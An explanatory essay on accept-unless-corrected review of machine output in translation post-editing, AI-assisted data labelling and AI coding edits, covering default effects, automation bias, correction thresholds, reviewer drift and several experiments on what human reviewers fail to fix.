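# Default acceptance of machine labels and the drift of human correction standards

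## What accept-unless-corrected review is and what can drift

Accept-unless-corrected review is a workflow in which a machine's output becomes the record unless a person changes it. Translation agencies use it when translators review machine translations instead of translating from scratch. Companies that prepare training data for AI use it when annotators, the people who label text or images, confirm or change labels that a model has filled in. Programmers use it when they review an AI agent's edits to their files. The workflow is attractive because confirming an output usually takes less time than producing one.

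The drawback is harder to see because the record doesn't distinguish outputs that someone checked and found right from outputs that nobody read carefully. Organisations may later train models on such records. If reviewers gradually let more pass, or come to see the machine's usual outputs as normal, the records will increasingly reflect what the machine tends to produce, even though nobody decided that they should.

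### Three forms of the workflow

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Suppose a German manual says "Der Filter muss nicht gewechselt werden", which means that the filter does not need changing, and the machine translates it as "The filter must not be changed". The English is fluent, but the meaning is wrong. The translator has to notice the error and retype part of the sentence to correct it. In the tool that Matecat's *Edit your translation* describes, the translator can accept the sentence by pressing Ctrl+Enter. This confirms it and saves it in the translation memory, a database of past translations that the tool offers again when the same text comes up. Translators can also select many sentences and mark them all as translated at once.

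Tools differ in how they treat a machine translation that the translator doesn't edit. In Matecat, a sentence the translator opens and leaves stays a draft and does not enter the memory. Smartling, another translation platform, counts anything a person submits in an editing or review step as human translation, so machine text submitted unchanged enters the memory on publication. The same can happen to text nobody submitted, if an automatic rule for idle text moves it to publication. Customers can keep unedited machine text out of the memory by using a separate step, Post-Machine Revision.

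Pre-annotation means showing annotators a machine-proposed label to confirm or change. The data-labelling company Appen offers it for multiple-choice questions, with one option already selected. An annotator who disagrees clicks another option. In the sample record in Appen's guide to *Annotate With AI*, the question asks for the current capital of Russia, and the model has wrongly chosen St Petersburg instead of Moscow. The annotator left that choice in place, so the record holds "st_petersburg" twice, once as the model's label and once as the person's. Appen says the contributor "agreed" with the model, but the two fields don't show whether the annotator checked the answer or just clicked submit. Because Appen stores the model's label beside the final one, a later auditor can at least see which labels people changed.

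Disagreeing with a machine label can take more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), annotators checked emissions figures from company reports, each introduced as the figure "according to the AI". Agreeing took one click, but some of the annotators who disagreed also had to find the right value in a table and type it in. In Label Studio, a labelling tool from HumanSignal, a project setting automatically copies the model's predictions into each new annotation, so the annotator starts with a form that is already filled in.

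AI-written code may already be in place before its review begins. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a web form reject impossible dates, and the agent changes four files. In one common set-up of Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, described in *Review and revert agent changes*, the agent's edits are already on disk when the programmer sees them highlighted. The programmer can press Keep or Undo, or rewrite the lines by hand. If the programmer does none of these, any run or test still uses the changed files, and staging them (marking them for the next saved version of the project) automatically keeps the edits. An older mode can also keep edits after a set delay, but VS Code's *AI settings reference* lists the default delay as zero, which turns the feature off. In *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, ivan_terrible, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, asked what the accept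 button was for, since ignoring an edit seemed to have the same effect as accepting it.

Larger changes often reach a project as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes after others have reviewed it. If the project requires approvals, the changes can't be merged until reviewers give them. But a reviewer approves the request as a whole, so lines that nobody objected to are merged with the rest. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a reviewer who wants changes from Copilot, GitHub's assistant, writes a comment addressed to it or adds corrections directly. If Copilot requests a review from someone, that person's approval does not count towards the required number, so someone else must approve too. Administrators can now let Copilot's own review count as an approval, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains, though the setting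 is off by default.

If a reviewer takes no action on an item, some of these tools treat it as accepted and others keep it pending. Submitting an item unchanged accepts it in all of them and is usually much less work than correcting it.

### Default effects and automation bias

People tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing, which is called the default effect. The standard example is organ donation. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of donation policy, describes a 2003 study in which the behavioural scientists Eric J. Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and to confirm or change their donor status. The share who chose to be donors was 42% when the default was not to donate and 82% when the default was to donate, even though changing the answer took one mouse click.

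Johnson and Goldstein suggested that defaults influence choices because people may read them as recommendations, changing them takes effort, and giving up the existing state can feel like a loss. These reasons apply fairly well to review, since a filled-in label looks like advice, correcting it takes typing, and a reviewer who overwrites it takes on a responsibility that one who presses Enter may not feel. In organ donation, however, the 2019 review treats presumed consent as only one of many factors in how many organs hospitals transplant, so a default can change people's recorded choices far more than it changes the eventual outcome.

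Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The counts given here are from Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*. Eighty students took part. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed an average of 0.18. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, even though they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

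Skitka calls a missed event an omission error and a wrongly followed instruction a commission error. Leaving a wrong label in place resembles a commission error, while overlooking an object that the machine never marked is closer to an omission error. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with about 84 for students without it. A reviewer can do better overall with a machine but worse on the cases that the machine gets wrong.

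### Counting the two kinds of mistake

A reviewer who goes through machine outputs can go wrong in two ways. Undercorrection is leaving a wrong output unchanged, and overcorrection is changing an output that was right. Beck and colleagues lay the possibilities out in a two-by-two table. Here is an invented case of 100 labels, of which the machine got 80 right:

| | Machine was right (80) | Machine was wrong (20) |
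|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer leaves it** | 72, correctly accepted | 6, undercorrection |
| **Reviewer changes it** | 8, overcorrection | 14, correctly changed |

Each rate uses its own column as the base. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong outputs accepted, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The overcorrection rate is the share of right outputs changed, 8 of 80, or 10%. If every correction of a wrong label puts the right one in its place, the finished record has 86 right labels where the machine alone had 80. (In practice a reviewer can also replace one wrong label with another, and in translation, where a sentence has many acceptable versions, somebody first has to decide what counts as wrong.)

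An ordinary log contains only the row totals, which here are 78 labels left alone and 22 changed by the reviewer. Splitting those totals into columns requires independent knowledge of the right answers, and a company that had this for every item would have little need for the review.

A reviewer's results depend on two properties, the correction threshold and sensitivity. The correction threshold is how likely or how serious an error must seem before the reviewer changes the label. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, whatever the threshold. Two reviewers may be equally good at spotting doubtful labels but tolerate different amounts of doubt. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, take the distinction from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell a signal from noise from the amount of evidence a person demands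 before acting. They stress that overall accuracy can hide a shift in the threshold, since one reviewer may pass more bad outputs and another wrongly change more good ones while both make the same number of mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly distinguishes people's general readiness to accept advice from AI from their ability to tell good advice from bad.

Suppose now that, some months later, the same reviewer changes only 16 labels in 100 instead of 22. At least three quite different stories fit:

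| | Wrong labels changed | Right labels changed | Undercorrection rate | Overcorrection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (22 changes) | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 30% | 10% |
| Better machine (16 changes) | 7 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 30% | 10% |
| Laxer threshold (16 changes) | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 40% | 5% |
| Poorer detection (16 changes) | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 60% | 10% |

If the machine improves, the reviewer works as before but has fewer errors to find. If the reviewer's threshold becomes laxer, they need more convincing before changing a label, so they change fewer wrong labels and fewer right ones. If their detection worsens, for example through tiredness or inattention, they still make needless changes at the old rate but catch far fewer real errors. A manager who sees only the drop from 22 to 16 cannot tell which of these has happened, and several may happen together.

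A laxer threshold can also reduce the total number of errors. In this example, the finished record has 12 wrong labels, down from 14 at the start, because the reviewer now changes fewer correct labels to wrong ones. Whether the record is better depends on the kind of errors. In a safety manual, two more missed warnings could easily matter more than four fewer needless changes of wording.

### Three changes that people call drift

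An immediate shift occurs when seeing a suggestion changes a person's judgement of the current item. One cause is anchoring, in which a value people have already seen pulls their own judgement towards it. The shift can be complete on the first item, so it involves no change over time. Researchers measure it by comparing assisted labels, from people who saw the machine's suggestion, with blind labels, from people who did not. Both groups should label the same items, and researchers should choose at random who sees the suggestions. Benk and Miller, for example, randomly assigned 290 people to five conditions, one of which had no AI assistance. One session is enough for such a comparison, but it cannot show how months of the work affect someone.

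Standard drift is a change over time in what reviewers treat as an error worth correcting. Researchers studying it need to follow the same reviewers, because a difference between last year's reviewers and this year's may come from new people joining. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Researchers also need some material that stays constant, because the machine may have improved in the meantime.

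*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses the same ambiguity when the reviewer is a language model that scores another system's answers. A falling score may mean that the system got worse or that the judge changed. Li has the current judge rescore, at regular intervals, a fixed set of items that humans labelled before monitoring began. Because the items and labels stay the same, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. The same reasoning applies to human reviewers, except that they may recognise items they have seen before. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted in the material, avoid this problem if each new batch is about as hard as the last. Each batch also needs outputs known to be correct, because a reviewer who catches more planted mistakes may just be changing more outputs overall, whether or not they are wrong.

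Examination boards have studied drift in human markers for much longer. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007) used benchmark essays to examine whether the people marking an American school examination changed over time. It treated their severity and accuracy separately, which is close to the split between threshold and sensitivity. A reviewer's standard can also change for reasons other than carelessness. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) uses "criteria drift" to mean that people revise their criteria as they grade the outputs of language models. A reviewer who stops correcting a certain phrase may have learnt that it is standard usage in the field. Seeded errors can show that the reviewer's behaviour changed, but someone still has to judge whether the new standard is better.

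The training target is the set of labels, edits or preferences that a model is trained to reproduce, and it can change even if every reviewer's threshold stays the same. The reviewer from the start of the example lets through 6 wrong machine labels in every 100. If a company runs 100 of every 1,000 items through assisted review and has people label the rest without seeing the machine's labels, about 6 of the 1,000 final labels are accepted machine errors. If it later runs 900 of them through assisted review, about 54 are. Conversely, reviewers may grow laxer for months with little effect on the target if the company keeps unedited machine output out of its training data.

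Evidence about the target therefore has to come from the stored data, with a record of where each label came from and whether a person changed it. The most direct test is to sample successive versions of the dataset, have new people label the same items blind under the same instructions, and check whether the stored labels move away from the blind ones and towards the model's own. High agreement among the original annotators is a poor substitute because, as Beck and colleagues point out, it may overstate quality when the same suggestions have influenced them all.

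## How a reviewer decides whether an error is worth correcting

Reviewers seldom know for certain that an output is wrong. They have a suspicion and must decide whether it justifies the work of a correction. A simple rule describes what a careful reviewer would do: change the output if the probability that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss from leaving an error in, is greater than the cost of correcting it. With q for the probability, L for the loss and C for the cost, the reviewer corrects when

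q × L > C, which is the same as q > C/L.

If missing an error is ten times as bad as having to make a correction, the reviewer should change any output with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Near that threshold, about nine in ten changes are unnecessary, but the harm prevented by the tenth makes up for the effort of making all ten. If missing an error is only twice as bad, the chance has to exceed 50%. If it is less bad than having to make the correction, the reviewer should leave the error in even when they are sure of it, as with a clumsy but clear phrase in an internal memo.

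### From suspicion to a cut-off

To estimate q, the reviewer has to combine the machine's overall error rate with how suspicious this particular output looks. Signal detection theory, which Benk and Miller use, provides a way to do this.

It is easier to work in odds than in probabilities. A 10% chance of being wrong is the same as odds of 1 to 9. In odds, the rule becomes

q/(1 − q) > C/(L − C).

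Let p be the machine's error rate. Before reading the output, the odds that it is wrong are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading it are those starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio R, which is how many times more common this appearance is among wrong outputs than among right ones. The reviewer therefore corrects when

R > (1 − p)/p × C/(L − C).

The right-hand side is the strength of evidence that the reviewer needs, and it grows as the machine makes fewer errors.

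To put numbers on R, suppose that every output arouses some level of suspicion, s. In the standard model, suspicion follows a bell curve centred on 0 for right outputs and a bell curve of the same width centred on d′ ("d prime") for wrong ones. The distance d′, counted in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity. With d′ = 2, a reviewer who drew the line halfway between the two centres would misjudge about 16% of the wrong outputs and 16% of the right ones. At any level of suspicion, R is the height of the wrong outputs' curve divided by the height of the right outputs' curve:

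R = exp(−(s − d′)²/2) ÷ exp(−s²/2) = exp(d′s − d′²/2).

Substituting this into the inequality, taking logarithms and solving for s gives the cut-off t, above which the reviewer should correct:

t = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × C/(L − C)].

The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong outputs that fall below t, and the overcorrection rate is the share of correct outputs that fall above it.

### Why a better machine makes a careful reviewer laxer

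For a reviewer with d′ = 2 who considers a missed error ten times as bad as making a correction, the cut-off rises from 0.33 to 1.64 when the machine's error rate falls from 30% to 3%. The expression in square brackets is about 0.26 at the 30% error rate (logarithm about −1.35) and about 3.59 at 3% (logarithm about 1.28). The last column below shows what would happen if the reviewer kept the old cut-off with the better machine.

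| | 30% wrong, best cut-off | 3% wrong, best cut-off | 3% wrong, old cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.33 | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| Undercorrection rate | 5% | 36% | 5% |
| Overcorrection rate | 37% | 5% | 37% |
| Wrong outputs left, per 1,000 items | 14 | 11 | 1 |
| Right outputs changed, per 1,000 items | 261 | 49 | 361 |
| Total cost per 1,000 items, in corrections | 688 | 176 | 404 |

The machine makes a tenth as many errors as before, but the errors left in the record fall only from about 1.4% to 1.1% of items. The improvement mostly saves the reviewer time, since they now change about 68 items in 1,000 instead of about 547. At some intermediate error rates, the record gets slightly worse. For example, when 10% of outputs are wrong, the best cut-off is exactly 1, and errors remain in about 1.6% of items.

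A reviewer can leave more outputs unchanged without becoming lazy if the machine's error rate has fallen. Consider an output with a suspicion level of 1, which is equally common among right and wrong outputs, so its chance of being wrong is just the machine's error rate. The reviewer changes it when that rate is 30%, well above the 10% line, but leaves it after an equally careful reading when the rate is 3%. The reviewer still changes everything with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, but an output now has to look much more suspicious to reach 10%. Anyone who judges the correction threshold by what the reviewer changes will therefore find that it has become laxer. Keeping the old suspicion cut-off would leave only about one error in 1,000 items, but at a total burden equivalent to 404 corrections, compared with 300 for accepting everything unread.

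The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the machine's error rate, notices when it changes, and can spot the remaining errors as easily as the old ones. If the better machine makes subtler errors and the reviewer's sensitivity drops to d′ = 1, a reviewer using the best cut-off accepts 78% of them, and 2.3% of items end up wrong, which is more than with the poor machine.

Another assumption is that the only harm from a needless change is the time it takes. This is often reasonable in translation, where one acceptable sentence may replace another. But in a yes-or-no labelling task, changing a correct label makes it wrong. If that does as much harm as a missed error, the reviewer should change a label only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 55%. The best undercorrection rates then become 32% with the poor machine and 80% with the good one.

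The rule also leaves out the effort of reading. At a 3% error rate, review with the best cut-off saves the equivalent of 124 corrections per 1,000 items compared with accepting everything unread. At least by this calculation, reading an item carefully isn't worthwhile if it takes more than about an eighth of the effort of correcting one.

Finally, a reviewer can choose an error threshold that is sensible for them but much too lax for the organisation. A translator spends their own time on a correction, while the client and the readers bear most of the harm from a missed error. If a miss is only as bad for the reviewer as making three corrections, rather than ten, they will let through 65% of the good machine's errors. They are even less likely to consider the harm done if somebody later trains a model on the record.

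### Checking and avoiding work in surveys

Survey organisations have long used a similar kind of review, called dependent verification, in which a second person looks for errors in the first person's result. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments with two such jobs. People who checked assigned codes missed at least half of the errors. People who checked a list of the housing units in an area, from which a survey draws its sample, added only 81% of the missing units. Independent verification, in which the checker cannot see the earlier result, reduces the problem, but it costs more, and the independent checkers make mistakes too.

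Checkers leave both omissions and wrong entries uncorrected. In the repeated-listing experiment of *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing*, people who received an existing list to update tended not to add missing units or delete units that didn't belong there. They treated the list as right. This could be because changing it takes work or because the existing entries anchored their judgement.

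Research on filter questions separates the role of effort more clearly, because people usually know the true answers. A filter question determines whether further questions apply. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) gives the example "Have you ever held a full-time job?" If the answer is yes, the interviewer asks when, for how many hours a week and in what industry, then moves on to part-time jobs. In this interleaved format, people can learn that each yes brings more questions. In the grouped format, the interviewer asks all the filter questions first, so people can't learn this before answering them. People say yes less often in the interleaved format.

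Fewer yeses could mean that people are avoiding follow-up questions, or that people in the grouped format agree too readily. To test both explanations, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, linked answers from a telephone survey to administrative records. They found strong support for avoidance, though it did not always occur, and less support for agreeing too readily. The grouped format gave more accurate answers.

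An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion about effort but not about accuracy. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format*, found that the gap between the formats grew as people answered more filter questions, and that it was larger when the follow-ups were harder. This is what one would expect if people learn which answer creates more work for them. But where the researchers could check answers against records, they found no sign that the grouped format made answers more accurate. People also left more follow-up questions unanswered in that format.

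Bach and colleagues found only limited evidence, in four sets of survey data from the Netherlands, the United States and Germany, that people who are reluctant to take part in a survey are more likely to cut it short. Whether respondents avoid work therefore seems to depend at least partly on how the questions are set up, and not just on how unwilling the respondents are.

A labelling tool that asks for the right value whenever someone clicks "incorrect" has the same structure as the interleaved survey format. But a survey respondent who says no to avoid more questions usually knows that the answer is false, while a reviewer may only have a doubt and decide not to pursue it.

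### The emissions-table experiment

Beck and colleagues applied this research to AI-assisted labelling. They took their hypotheses from Lyberg and colleagues' account of dependent verification, in which checkers save mental effort, rely on rules of thumb and let their feelings about a source affect their judgement. Beck and colleagues did not set out to test the threshold rule, but the three things they varied correspond roughly to its terms.

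The participants were 2,784 US residents whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Everyone checked the AI's supposed figures against the same ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. They randomly assigned people to eight groups in a 2×2×2 design:

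- Half the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure.
- The figures for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of these had wrong figures and three had right ones.

The typing requirement makes a correction take more effort, so the threshold rule predicts fewer changes of every kind. The results roughly matched this prediction. Participants who had to type made fewer corrections, accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones. They handled 68% of the tables correctly, compared with 66% for the other participants, but the researchers found no difference in accuracy after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have discouraged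 needless changes about as much as useful ones.

The increase in accepted errors is the least certain part of this. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral dissertation, prints the regression table from an earlier version of the paper. The falls in corrections and in overcorrection are statistically significant there, but the rise in undercorrection is not. (Because of how Beck built the model, these estimates apply to people who had no bonus offer and saw three right figures first.)

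*Harvard Data Science Review* published the paper in April 2026. In that version's abstract, Beck and colleagues write that people who had to type corrections made fewer of them and accepted more wrong suggestions. They don't mention that overcorrection fell or that accuracy held up. Someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude that the typing requirement made the labels worse, which the results do not support. The researchers' advice to consider having one group judge the figures and another type the corrections has the same problem, since this might well catch more errors but could also bring back the needless changes.

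Beck and colleagues found that showing people three wrong figures at the start had no clear effect on any of their measures, though it should have made people think that the AI is often wrong and so correct more of what followed. They suggest that participants may already have had firm views about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. Either would be a problem for the worked example above, in which the reviewer adjusts to the machine's error rate. However, three tables give people very little experience of the AI, and experiments on rare errors give them far more.

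The bonus had no clear effect either. It was small, and most people could not expect to win it. The researchers also think participants may already have been doing their best. In Beck's earlier analysis, people who had both the bonus offer and the typing requirement made fewer corrections than expected from the separate effects of each. This is odd for a reward for accuracy, and Beck found it hard to interpret.

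Attitudes to AI did predict behaviour. A week before the task, 3,187 people answered six questions about AI and automation. Of these, 1,230 went on to check the tables, making up 44% of the final sample. Those with more favourable views accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. People seem to have differed more in how readily they rejected figures than in how well they told right figures from wrong ones.

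The sceptics were also more accurate overall, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so the test favoured anyone generally inclined to reject figures. With a machine that is wrong 3% of the time, the same inclination could easily produce more needless changes than useful ones. The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

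In the 2025 abstract, Beck and colleagues wrote that people who favoured automation showed "dangerous overreliance" on the suggestions. In the 2026 version, they softened this to say that such people accepted incorrect suggestions more often. They still call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors, but a table in Beck's dissertation gives reason to doubt that ranking. Participants with more favourable attitudes had about 1.4 times the odds of accepting a wrong figure as those with less favourable attitudes. Participants who identified as Black had about 2.1 times the odds of those who identified as Asian. Time also mattered more than attitudes, with the slower three quarters of participants having only a little over half the odds of the fastest quarter. These estimates come from an earlier version of the analysis, and comparing their sizes is a crude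 way to rank predictors, but they don't put attitudes clearly first.

In a summary on Eckman's website, Beck and colleagues make the stronger claim that who does the reviewing matters more than how well the AI performs. But they varied the AI's accuracy only in the first three tables, and after that everyone saw the same mix of right and wrong figures.

The largest differences in the experiment were between kinds of error. Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the AI had apparently taken a figure from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules for which figures count to spot, although every screen showed a summary of those rules. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure from a BlackBerry table, where confirming it required knowing two ways of measuring emissions from purchased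 electricity.

With so few tables, some of these differences may come from the particular tables and not from the kinds of error. But a gap as wide as 82% to 31% probably reflects sensitivity more than threshold. Someone who doesn't understand the rule has little reason to suspect the figure, however willing they are to make corrections. The errors that survive this kind of review will therefore tend to be misapplied rules, with far fewer slips that anyone can see. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not tell whether people would have made the same mistakes on their own or whether seeing a wrong figure made it harder to find the right one.

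## How fluent output and the editing interface change what translators fix

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught most wrong digits but few misapplied rules. Some errors in machine translation are also harder to notice than others. A translator can see a wrong verb ending in the translated sentence itself, but "The filter must not be changed" looks fine until someone compares it with the German. As machine translation becomes more fluent, a larger share of its remaining errors is likely to be the kind that translators can find only by checking the source.

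### What post-editors do and how researchers measure it

A post-editor normally sees the original and the machine's version side by side and types over whatever needs changing. Light post-editing involves only the changes needed to make the text acceptable, while full post-editing should produce a result as good as a careful human translation. *LangMark* (2025), a collection of post-edited translations, reprints the instructions for its linguists. They had to produce accurate text that reads as if it had been written in the target language, while keeping as much of the machine's output as possible. These demands conflict when a sentence is correct but stilted, and the translator has to decide whether a change is necessary. The instructions list typical errors, including word order copied from the source, odd punctuation and wrong word endings. An editor can spot most of these without reading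 the original.

The usual measure of how much a translator changed is the edit rate, or HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate). *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) calculates it by counting the words that the editor inserted, deleted, replaced or moved, and dividing by the sentence's length. Turning "The filter must not be changed" into "The filter does not need changing" replaces three words out of six, so the edit rate is 50%. The measure ignores whether a change was necessary, so replacing "begin" with "start" counts as much as replacing "left" with "right".

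To measure what editors miss, someone first has to mark the errors in the machine's draft. The missed-error rate is the share of those errors the editor left untouched. It is the undercorrection rate, counted per error instead of per output. The successful-edit rate is the share the editor corrected. The two rates don't add up to 100%, because editors sometimes fix an error only partly or replace it with another one.

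### Meaning errors in sentences that read well

In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten people, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on machine translations of TED talks from English into German. One speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", apparently meaning the ocean as it is now. In the machine translation, "today" instead described when the speaker looks. The editor chose a better verb and changed "today" to "daily", but kept the misreading. In another talk, the machine translation rendered the program name cadnano as "Caboano", and the wrong name stayed in the edited text.

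Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect, after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. Editors fix the more obvious problems but miss nearby mistakes in meaning that don't make the sentence less fluent. The researchers found the effect by reading through edits and picking out examples, so they don't report how common it was.

Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, compared how students edited two machine translations of a Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. In 2014, 43 students in Japan had edited a Japanese translation by Google's older statistical system. Yamada gave 28 similar students a translation by Google's newer neural system. Students corrected 77.7% of the 31 major errors in the older system's draft and 68% of the 10 in the newer system's draft. The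 finished translations were still better with the newer system, with an average of 3.2 major errors left instead of 6.9.

Yamada argues that the neural system made the same kinds of mistakes as the students, mainly mistranslations, while the old system made many that people easily notice, such as untranslated words. This is plausible, but the fall in the correction rate is weak evidence for it. Yamada reports in the conclusion that the difference was not significant, and with only ten major errors in the neural draft, one or two hard ones could lower the rate considerably.

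One sentence accounted for 38% of the errors that students left in the neural version. In the original, Gil Amelio of Apple "turned to NeXT Computer", but in the machine's Japanese he moved there. Students edited this sentence less than average, so most of them probably didn't suspect an error. They edited another sentence more than average, but with little success. In the original, Jobs "was credited" as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, but the machine translated this as joining as a member. Some students changed it to say that he had invested money, which was also wrong.

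Comparing two translation systems changes many things at once. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) instead used one model, GPT-5, with two prompts to produce two French versions of a 594-word British editorial about the future of the European Union. One prompt asked only for a translation. The other asked for varied wording and natural French, without structures copied from English. Twelve Master's students in translation, all native speakers of French with little training in post-editing, then had 110 minutes to edit one version each. The researchers assigned the versions at random and did not tell the students where the versions came from. Two experienced translators, who had agreed on a list of errors in each draft, then classified every edit, working separately.

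The table gives the averages over both annotators. The per-text figures follow from the annotators' printed totals.

| | Literal version | Idiomatic version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine's draft | 31 | 24 |
| Changes a student made | 36 | 21 |
| Missed-error rate | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Successful-edit rate | 30.6% | 15.2% |
| Machine errors left untouched per text | 15 | 17 |
| All problems in the finished text | 27 | 22 |

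(One student's rate in the paper is slightly off. With the right value, the successful-edit rate for the idiomatic version is 15.6%.)

Students left more errors untouched in the idiomatic version, although it had fewer to begin with. But the total in the last row, which also counts failed corrections and newly introduced errors, is lower for the idiomatic version. Students who edited the literal version introduced about six new errors each, compared with about two for the other group. The idiomatic group made fewer changes, both good and bad, as one would expect if they had a laxer correction threshold. When students tried to fix an error, they succeeded a little over half the time with either version, so the groups differed mainly in how often they tried. The counts also don't reflect severity, and the annotators considered some of the errors in the idiomatic version more serious.

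One of those errors was the omission of "European". The editorial described a war "that has horrified European populations". The literal version kept "populations européennes", while the idiomatic one had only "les opinions publiques", roughly "public opinion". Three of the six students did not restore the missing word. "Les opinions publiques" is good French, so a reader who looks only at the French cannot tell that anything is missing.

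Many students may have been looking mainly at the French. Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite a 2022 study by Volkart and colleagues, in which students left around half of the machine's errors uncorrected. Those students edited almost as if they had only the translation, unless the task made them read the source text first. Scourneau and De Faria Pires also suggest that the idiomatic version may have been harder to compare with the English because its sentences were structured differently, or that students became less watchful because it needed so little restructuring.

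The experiment can't separate these explanations. It had six students per version and a single text. Individual students missed between 26% and 81% of the errors in the literal version and between 54% and 88% in the idiomatic one, so the groups overlapped a good deal, and a few unusually careful students in one group could account for much of the gap. The two drafts also contained different errors. Perhaps the second prompt removed the errors that were easy to spot and left those that students would have missed even in a clumsy text. Planting identical errors in both versions would have tested this.

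Literal wording alone does not seem to prompt many edits. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that human revisers were more likely to change more literal drafts, but the correlation was only 0.03. That is statistically reliable in a large sample but almost useless for predicting whether a reviser will change a particular passage. People wrote the drafts in that study, so the result might differ for machine drafts.

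### How the task changes the amount of editing

Kreutzer and colleagues also had each participant mark the wrong words in 100 translated sentences and correct another 100 by typing. Participants left 26.2% of sentences untouched when marking but only 0.29% (three of about a thousand) when correcting. They also changed more than twice as many words as they marked.

Some of this difference arose because participants had no way to mark a missing word or a wrong word order. But many of the additional changes were unnecessary. For "It was a thick forest", the machine had used "dicker", a German word for "thick" that doesn't suit a forest. The editor rightly changed it to "dichten", but also replaced the plain "Es war" ("it was") with the more formal "Es handelte sich um". Someone asked to correct a sentence may feel they ought to improve it, and once they are typing, another change takes very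 little effort.

This result goes against the simple threshold rule that people make fewer changes when each one takes more work. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, yet participants found far more to change when correcting. In the emissions experiment, typing was extra work for anyone who rejected a figure. Here typing was the whole task, and participants seem to have taken it as an instruction to rewrite.

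Participants agreed less with one another about how much of a sentence was wrong when they marked errors (0.20) than when they corrected them (0.54), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were also less consistent with themselves in marking than in correcting when the same sentences came up again. The findings therefore don't justify concluding that marking captures people's real standards and that correcting inflates them.

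Translators asked to edit machine output sometimes leave sentences unchanged. In Sarti and colleagues' 2022 study, 18 professionals translated short English texts into six languages and edited machine translations of them. Those working into Dutch and Italian accepted roughly a quarter of Google Translate's sentences without changes, compared with about 3% for Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

The instructions professionals receive may also matter. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had 15 professionals post-edit English-Czech translations and 17 others review the results. The reviewers also received one translation system's raw output. The researchers told them that a text might be unedited machine output, and asked them to fix only true errors and ignore their own preferences. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change,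 the reviewers' version of the raw output scored 0.92 against the original, while the post-editors' version scored 0.80.

In Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*, Tamchyna suspects that the reviewers changed so little because they expected the translations to be correct. The instructions may also have contributed. Neither reason explains why the reviewers changed an existing human translation slightly more than the post-editors did (a similarity of 0.87 for the reviewers and 0.90 for the post-editors). Only one person at each stage worked on each version of a document, so the difference may partly reflect who got which text.

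An interface can also highlight possible errors. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professional translators, 24 of them in the main comparison. Twelve worked from English into Italian and twelve into Dutch, on medical abstracts and social media posts. In each language, three translators saw plain text and nine saw suspicious words highlighted, three for each source of highlights: a trained error detector, the translation model's own uncertainty, and changes that earlier translators had agreed on.

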